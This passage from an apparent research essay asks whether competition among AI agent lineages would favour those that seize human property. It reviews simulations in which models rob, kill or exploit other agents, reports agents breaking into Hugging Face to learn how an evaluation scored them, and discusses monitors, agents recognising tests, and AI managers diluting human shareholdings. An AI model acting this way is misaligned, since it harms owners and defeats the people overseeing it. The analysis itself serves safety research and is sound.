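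In eight of the ten runs that charged for tokens, all the final agents descended from a single founder. Selection was very strong because the average starting agent lost about 200 units a round and went bankrupt after about five rounds. A firm growing at 6% a year would take far longer to overtake one growing at 5%.

The experiment supports premise 1 for traits written into an agent's instructions. It also shows how selection could remove restraint as a side effect. Accuracy fell because careful arithmetic takes more tokens. Checking who owns a site also takes tokens, so selection for saving computing time might lead Birch's agents to stop checking, even if the stolen land added little to their growth.

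### Agents that can rob each other

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are We Moral?*, come closer to the selection argument because their agents could rob each other and have children of the same moral type. They simulated hunter-gatherers, mainly with GPT-5-mini. Each run began with eight agents, two of each of four types. Universal agents cared about everyone, reciprocal agents about those who cared in return, kin-focused agents about relatives, and selfish agents only about themselves. Agents could also gather plants, hunt together, share food and fight.

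The table gives the number of runs in which at least one agent of each type was alive after 80 steps.

| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful food | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to talk | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | **20** | **12** | **10** | **8** | **4** |

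Zhou and colleagues conclude that cooperation drives survival and that selection strongly disfavours selfishness. But their selfish agents also gave no food to their young, who were born weak and usually needed it. Selfish lineages might have died out for that reason even if robbery benefited the agents that did it.

A lineage that takes resources, such as Birch, would look after its own copies, so it would resemble the kin-focused type more than the selfish one. Kin-focused agents treated outsiders as a means to their own ends. When food was plentiful, they survived more often than the other types, and the same was true in tests with two other models. They did badly when food was scarce or agents had less time to talk.

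Agents in the simulation were also useful to each other, because hunting was safer in a group. An agent that robbed a neighbour could lose a hunting partner, a risk that would not arise in robbing a family that only collects rent. Victims could fight back, and no type of agent was permanently weaker than the rest.

When food was scarce, selfish agents sometimes killed each other as rivals, and kin-focused agents attacked selfish ones before they could do harm. This gives some support to Assadi's idea that robbers alarm those who might be robbed next. However, the selfish agents threatened everyone, and a lineage that robbed only humans would not.

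Some models attack other agents without being told to compete. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed pairs of agents on a grid with no food and gave each 20 units of energy. An agent could share its energy, or kill the other agent and take its energy. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials and two Gemini models in 50%, while the other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of trials. The percentages are all multiples of one-sixth, which suggests that each model had only six trials.

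Adding one sentence telling GPT-4o that it was a player in a simulation game cut its attack rate from 83% to 17%, so the original rate is a poor guide to how the model would treat a real owner. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, although Masumori and Ikegami suggest that larger models are more aggressive.

Killing the other agent in these trials prevented retaliation, but the two started with equal energy, so the attacker wasn't taking from a weaker owner. A kill also left the attacker with at most 40 units of energy, but reproducing took 150. In a larger simulation, agents could both attack and reproduce, but each population used a single model with the same instructions, so attackers had no inherited difference for selection to act on. The study also doesn't compare the growth of attackers with that of peaceful agents.

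The form of competition can matter as much as its intensity. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026), attacks disappeared when every agent survived but had to attract a mate to reproduce. Such agents gain by keeping others' goodwill, but that incentive would not protect a landowner whose goodwill is worth nothing to AI agents.

*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) compares altruistic and selfish groups of agents, with ten trials per condition. Some altruistic agents harvested so little that they starved, and smaller models often survived longer when instructed to be selfish. The experiment measured how long whole groups lasted, so it doesn't show whether selfish agents would have outgrown altruistic ones in the same group.

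### Exploiting a partner who gets no second chance

The repeated prisoner's dilemma can show what happens when victims have little chance to retaliate, although it has no property to steal. For *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments of this game. Most began with two copies each of two language models and ten standard strategies, including tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move. Each tournament had five phases, and between phases high scorers gained copies and low scorers lost them.

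Two cooperators got 3 points each per round, and two defectors got 1 each. If only one player defected, it got 5 and the other got nothing. Depending on the tournament, a match had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after each round. At 75%, a player that had just lost out to a defector had only a 25% chance of another round in which to respond, so it was a little like an owner who loses a farm and can do nothing about it.

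Suppose an opponent cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for the rest of the match. If each round is followed by another with probability *w*, the expected scores are

always cooperate: 3/(1 − *w*)

always defect: 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*)

Defecting is better when *w*, the chance that a match continues after each round, is below one-half. It should therefore be the better choice when matches have a 75% chance of ending after each round, but not when that chance is 10% or 25%.

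The results mostly fit. At 75%, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 2% of the time and grew from 2 copies to 16. A strategy that always opens by defecting took the remaining 8 places. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated 96% of the time and had no copies left by the third phase. At 25%, no strategy gained or lost a copy in the tournament with these models. At 10%, GPT-4o mini grew from 2 copies to 3 and Gemini stayed at 2.

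Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once and designed their copying rule to exaggerate differences in score. Luck could explain a gain of one copy, but it is less likely to explain Gemini's growth at 75%.

Of these experiments, that tournament comes closest to showing that exploitation makes a lineage grow. But every player could defect equally easily, and the defectors did better only while they had cooperators to exploit. Once the cooperators had died out, the remaining players made up a larger share of the population but mostly earned 1 point a round from each other, a third of what cooperators earn from each other.

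Other evolutionary experiments have more complicated outcomes. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) starts with equal numbers of cooperative agents, deceptive agents and agents that simply pursue their own payoff, all using the model Kimi-K2. In one game, the payoff-seeking agents displaced the other two types. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates people who copy the AI model that more successful users choose and the attitude those users ask it to adopt. After 2,000 generations with occasional random changes, no single choice had taken over completely.

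### The first experiments and what later models did

Experiments from 2024 had already shown that models differ greatly. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), twelve agents played a game in which one agent gave up some of its resources and another received twice that amount. After twelve rounds, the richer half survived and passed on their strategies as advice to six new agents. Vallinder and Hughes repeated this for ten generations, with five runs per model.

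Agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to cooperate in three of their five runs, while agents using GPT-4o grew poorer over the generations in all five of theirs. In the three successful Claude runs, the first generation gave away at least 50% on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. This could be a threshold of trust like the one in the Stag Hunt, but five runs are too few to be sure.

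An agent in this game could refuse to give resources, but it couldn't enrich itself by taking them. In one version, it could spend its own resources to destroy some of another agent's as a punishment. Agents using Gemini 1.5 Flash did this in 14% of encounters and ended up poorer. New agents also rewrote the advice they received, so some of the change might have come from the rewriting rather than from selection. The random copying in Pilgrim and colleagues' control helps to separate these two effects.

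In *Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024), nine agents using GPT-3.5 Turbo could farm, trade or rob. A victim could resist, or submit permanently to the robber in return for protection from others. In the basic version, one agent eventually became the superior of all the others. Across 85 runs, robberies fell from 39% of all actions before this happened to 4% afterwards, and trade rose from 13% to 23%.

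This is weak evidence that a powerful protector makes property safe, because agents that submitted to a superior weren't allowed to refuse when it robbed them. The instructions had also told agents to be self-centred.

Before any agents submitted, fights were fairly even, with an agent one standard deviation stronger than average beating one equally far below average only about 60% of the time. Robbers could increase their income by stealing land, since each unit of land produced half a unit of food on average whenever its owner farmed. But agents didn't reproduce, so successful robbers couldn't become more common.

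Newer models have not been consistently more peaceful or more aggressive than older ones. GPT-4o often attacked when it was short of energy, whereas the newer GPT-4.1 didn't. In Payne and Alloui-Cros's last tournament, models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each cooperated more than 92% of the time. Models are hard to compare across studies because the rules differ, and Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved very differently from one tournament to another.

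### The break-in at Hugging Face

AI agents have also intruded on other people's property outside simulations. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published its findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR concluded that the agents' behaviour seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the evaluation scored them.

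Pressure to complete a task may therefore be enough to make agents disregard ownership, even if doing so doesn't leave them with more successors than other agents. The agents also seem to have been looking for information about a test, whereas a lineage of agents that takes from others seizes resources it can use to grow.

### The experiment that is missing

The table compares the main studies on the points that matter most for the selection argument.

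| Study | Did success lead to more copies? | Could agents exploit someone unable to retaliate? | Did exploitation raise growth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilgrim and colleagues | Yes | No | Not tested |
| Zhou and colleagues | Yes, through children | Victims could fight back | Not measured separately |
| Masumori and Ikegami | Only within a single type | Yes, by killing | Not measured |
| Payne and Alloui-Cros | Yes | Often, in very short matches | Yes, in very short matches |
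| Vallinder and Hughes | Yes, through advice | Agents could only withhold or destroy | Not measured separately |
| Dai and colleagues | No | Yes, after submission | Agents didn't multiply |

None of these studies follows competing lineages for many generations when they can either buy or seize a weak owner's property. Researchers could adapt Pilgrim and colleagues' market to do this. Agents would need sites to multiply, and owners who almost always lost fights would hold many of them. Some agents would begin with instructions to respect owners, and their successors would inherit reworded versions. A control in which agents were copied at random would show how much restraint disappeared through rewording alone.

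Experiments can test Mohseni's condition. In the earlier example, where restrained lineages leave humans 5% of resources and caught takers lose 40% of theirs, taking should spread only if monitors catch fewer than 12.5% of takers. If restraint survived at a detection rate of 5%, something missing from the model would be protecting the owners. For example, they might be better trading partners than they are in the model.

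The experiment could test whether agents that begin by buying land still buy it hundreds of generations later, when their competitors can take it for less. The researchers would still have to decide how much a stolen site adds to growth, so the results wouldn't show whether human property will matter that much in a real economy.

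## How restraint could survive competition

Lineages of AI agents that leave human property alone could survive competition if restraint barely slowed them down, if the competition ended early, if agents that took property lost more than they gained, or if people held their wealth in forms that were hard to seize.

### Copying everything except the seizure

A lineage's values need not affect how fast it grows if it can act on them later. Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, which builds on this idea, is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size can use an analogous one and gain about as much influence. If the unaligned AI gets rich by building chip plants, an aligned AI can build the same plants and give the profits to its owners, who can decide later what to do with the money.

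Christiano doesn't think the assumption is strictly true, though he considers it a good approximation. He lists eleven ways it could fail:

1. People may learn to build capable AI without learning to give it their values.
2. Values may drift from one generation to the next.
3. Institutions may pursue goals of their own, and some goals may make them more effective than others.
4. People need a livable planet, so an AI that doesn't need one can threaten them with a plague.
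5. If an AI does whatever a person wants, rivals can redirect it by manipulating that person.
6. Some values are easier to spread by persuasion than others.
7. A minority may win concessions by threatening to destroy everything.
8. Reckless agents can use strategies that risk destroying the world.
9. AIs with simple, explicit goals may find it easier to join forces.
10. Influence over simulated civilisations may matter in ways that are hard to predict.
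11. People care about things besides long-run influence, including how they acquire resources.

The last of these applies to Alder, whose agents can postpone being generous but not leaving a farm alone. Christiano thinks strong scruples about acquiring resources probably break the assumption, unless the majority can agree to crush anyone who lacks them. He guesses such complications won't make a large difference, but he isn't confident.

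A restrained lineage falls further behind when there is more to seize. Suppose restrained lineages own 99 units and takers own 1, the takers seize everything humans own, and all lineages grow at the same rate afterwards.

| Human holdings | Takers' share of AI resources after the seizure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 50.5% |
| 1,000 | 91% |

The restrained lineages' share falls only once, because they can copy whatever the takers do next. The bottom row is the least likely, because takers with 1 unit would have trouble defeating owners with 1,000 units.

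How an AI spends its own resources can matter as much as whether it steals other people's. In Christiano's example, an AI controls 1% of the world's resources and devotes all of them to influencing the future. If people devote only a tenth of theirs, the AI could end up with about 10% of the influence. He suggests that the majority might recover some of that influence by taxing savers.

Wei Dai raised a more serious objection in a comment on Christiano's post. He argued that an AI that defers to its user even when the user is wrong will do worse than one that doesn't, and that people may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano replied that users wouldn't have to plan the strategy themselves. They could ask the AI to acquire resources and keep its users in control, without telling it which company to start. But if Alder's agents must wait for people to approve each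 plan and Birch's agents can act without approval, Alder loses time every year, even when no human property is involved.

Researchers could test whether restraint puts AI agents at only a slight disadvantage by measuring how much getting approval and avoiding the property of unwilling owners slows their growth. If it reduces their growth rate by only a thousandth, a lineage that takes human resources would need about 6,600 doublings to become a hundred times larger than a restrained lineage that started at the same size, far more doublings than one solar system allows.

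### Ending the race

Restraint would stop being a disadvantage if the competition ended, and a singleton could end it by force. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, describes a singleton as controlling taxes and the allocation of territory, so it could tax agents that take resources until taking them was no longer profitable. It wouldn't have to run people's lives, since a superintelligent machine might guarantee security so discreetly that people hardly noticed it. But it would have to control every place that competitors could reach. Bostrom wouldn't count a government of the whole Earth as a singleton if space had independent colonies.

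Bostrom thinks a singleton is more likely than not to form eventually, but warns that a bad one would ruin a whole civilisation. When a country adopts disastrous policies, some of its people can leave and other countries can overtake it. A singleton would have no competitors and might last forever.

Several parties could also agree to end the race. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes how fishers in Alanya, Turkey, stopped overfishing in the 1970s. They limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day. The fishers enforced the rules themselves. Lineages could divide up asteroids in a similar way. But a fisher can see when somebody is in his spot, and a mining craft on a distant asteroid would be harder to watch.

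**Claims in space.** Governments could agree on rules for space before anyone can take much of it. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids states from claiming territory there, but it is unclear which private uses of space resources would violate it. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) suggests banning ownership of certain types or quantities of resources, or requiring many countries to approve a claim. Such rules could be set to take effect only once the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. New space laws could also require international agreement for any claim outside the solar system.

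*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* likewise recommends starting early on a legal framework for property beyond Earth. Forethought thinks the relevant governments and companies don't take such proposals seriously, presumably because they consider very rapid expansion into space extremely unlikely within 10 to 30 years. That may make it easier to add a clause now, while few people expect to lose from it.

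Uncertainty about who will win is one reason to sign a sharing agreement early. Forethought argues that a country should much prefer 80% of an enormous total to an 80% chance of all of it and a 20% chance of nothing. Once a country or a lineage knows it has won, it no longer has that reason to share.

Selection also shrinks the share of AI resources held by lineages willing to sign a treaty. Suppose enforcing a treaty takes two-thirds of all AI resources, and the willing lineages start with 80%. If the others grow ten percentage points a year faster, the willing lineages fall below two-thirds after about seven years, or about seventy if the gap is one point. The faster-growing lineages might still want a treaty later, because fighting each other wastes resources, but they would probably insist on keeping what they had taken.

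Assadi notes that AI systems whose goals have drifted could perhaps return to an earlier saved state. This could restore restraint within a lineage, but it wouldn't reverse the gains of a rival that had grown faster in the meantime.

The drawback of signing early is that nobody yet knows how best to divide space, so Forethought suggests agreements that expire unless the parties renew them. Intelsat, the first global network of communications satellites, began under interim agreements, which made it easier for countries other than the United States to join. Its members began negotiating permanent terms five years later. But if takers grew much stronger before a space treaty expired, they could demand better terms at renewal.

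**Agreements among AI agents.** AI agents might reach a deal without governments, for example by jointly building "treaty bots" to enforce it. Assadi worries about hidden back doors and cites a 2015 programming contest in which contestants had to write software for checking nuclear warheads that looked trustworthy to expert judges but secretly gave false results. The winning program changed how many bytes of data it analysed, so that an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead.

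A moral code could also be self-enforcing. In Bostrom's example, its followers treat one another better than they treat everyone else, so outsiders gain by joining. Suppose a lineage loses 4 units a year by following the code, and gains 10 units a year from better treatment if all the others follow it. If that gain is proportional to the share of others who follow the code, joining becomes worthwhile once the share exceeds 40%.

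Such a code might leave humans out. If a lineage gave up 1 a year to protect only AI property, it would benefit from joining once just over 10% had joined, so the narrower code could start more easily. Once every lineage followed it, none would gain by extending it to people who had nothing to offer in return. A treaty among AI agents could exclude people for the same reason, just as the Berlin Conference set rules for Africa without African governments. People would have a better chance of being included if they negotiated while they still controlled launch sites and chip plants.

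The best sign that an agreement protects people would be the strongest signatory losing a dispute with human owners and giving up their land, even though it could have kept the land by force.

### Making takers grow more slowly

Even if the race continues, taking won't spread if takers lose more than they gain by it. Mohseni's condition counts only what monitors confiscate. Takers may also lose trade and have to spend more on force, so the full condition is

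expected confiscation + lost trade + cost of force > gain from taking.

Suppose taking resources from humans would add 2 percentage points a year to Birch's growth if nobody responded. Each year, monitors have a 10% chance of catching Birch, and they confiscate 10% of its resources when they do, which lowers its expected growth by 1 point. Boycotts lower it by another 0.7 points and the use of force by 0.5. Together these measures lower Birch's growth by 2.2 points, so it grows 0.2 points a year more slowly than Alder, though no single measure would have been enough to offset the gain from taking.

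With a margin this small, it takes about 1,200 years for takers' share of all AI resources to fall from 10% to 1%. Mistaken punishment can also reverse the result. If monitors wrongly punish 4% of restrained lineages each year, with the same 10% confiscation, average growth across restrained lineages falls by 0.4 percentage points and takers again grow faster.

Rapid growth can make a fixed fine trivial. Suppose Birch has 100 units, steals 10 and doubles its total every year. An immediate fine of 30 would take more than a quarter of its 110 units. But if the case lasts three years, Birch has 880 units by then, and the same fine takes about 3% of them. The court would have to take 80 units just to remove what the stolen 10 had grown into.

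A deposit could make penalties easier to collect. Assadi describes a proposal by Jon Hovi and colleagues that countries signing an environmental treaty should deposit large sums with a third party as security. An AI lineage could pay a similar deposit before it received permission to build. The deposit would have to grow as the lineage grew, and whoever held it would need protection from the lineage.

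Developers could also build fewer agents that take people's resources. Forethought recommends requiring AI to follow the law, mainly to prevent coups, along with thorough testing and limits on what even senior executives can access. An agent trained to follow the law should also refuse to forge a property title. It might still use eminent domain or lobby for a law that made seizure legal. If the law does stop it from taking land, it grows more slowly than unrestricted agents unless sanctions slow them down too.

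Strong defences can protect owners without any agreement among rivals. In the earlier contest, the substation was worth 144 to Birch. If Birch's force is a quarter as effective as the owners', they can make any attack unprofitable by spending 36 on defence. If it is four times as effective, they must spend 576.

Assadi gives the example of hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands, who escaped competition from farming peoples until ships could reach them. He notes that distances in space might also favour defenders one day. But people on Earth would live among the AI agents they needed protection from, and better technology could end any defensive advantage, as better ships ended the islanders'.

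Sanctions are hardest to impose on the largest takers. Christiano points out that a majority doesn't need to copy a harmful minority, because the majority can stop them. That works only while takers are a minority and the others are willing to spend resources on enforcement. If Birch controls half the economy, a boycott may hurt everyone else as much as it hurts Birch.

Regulators could estimate the chance of detection by staging thefts and counting how many the monitors notice, although an agent might behave differently if it recognised a test. A better sign would be that lineages known to take resources, including the largest, lost market share for several years to restrained lineages in the same business. Even this comparison could miss a successful taker that nobody had caught.

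### Holding assets that are hard to seize

People could also protect themselves by owning small shares of many firms. Robbing an isolated farm harms only one family, whereas broad shareholdings spread the loss and leave each firm with less to gain. Suppose there are 100 equal firms and people own a tenth of the total. If they own ten firms outright, a firm that stops honouring their shares gains all its profits and costs them a tenth of their wealth. If they own a tenth of every firm, it gains only a tenth of its profits and costs them a hundredth of their wealth.

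If people and AI agents own shares through the same funds, a firm can't easily cancel only the human claims. The AI agents' interest in secure property would then help protect people too. Shares in firms that expand into space would also keep gaining value after Earth's resources had become a tiny part of the economy.

A restrained lineage can acquire land without slowing its growth if it pays in shares. Suppose Alder has 100 units and wants a site worth 10. If it pays cash, it still has 100 units, including the site. If it pays with new shares, it has 110, as many as Birch has after stealing a similar site. The family that sold the land now owns one-eleventh of Alder. Alder keeps pace with Birch as long as the family leaves its share of the profits in the firm. If the family spends that share, Alder's growth falls from 5% to about 4.5% a year. Paying in shares doesn't help when owners refuse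 to sell.

The main weakness of shares is that they depend on courts. Suppose people own 60 of a firm's 100 shares, and its AI managers issue 900 new shares to their own lineage for almost nothing. The human stake falls from 60% to 6%, even though people still own all 60 of their shares. A judge could cancel the new shares, but the ruling would matter only if someone could enforce it. The Cherokees, for example, lost their land despite winning in the Supreme Court.

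Shareholders may be easier to rob than farmers, because AI managers already control a firm's machines and bank accounts. People might therefore do best to keep direct control of the land and power stations they need to survive, and hold shares for growth. Neither kind of property would protect them from an AI that could threaten to kill them, which is the fragility Christiano describes.

Market prices could show whether people trust these claims. Suppose Birch issues two kinds of share that each pay 5 a year, one of which only humans may own. At an interest rate of 5%, a share certain to keep paying is worth 100. If buyers expect a 2% chance each year that Birch will permanently stop paying its human shareholders, the human share is worth about 71. If the two prices stayed close together even after Birch became strong enough to ignore the courts, that would be a good sign that buyers expected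 it to keep paying its human shareholders.
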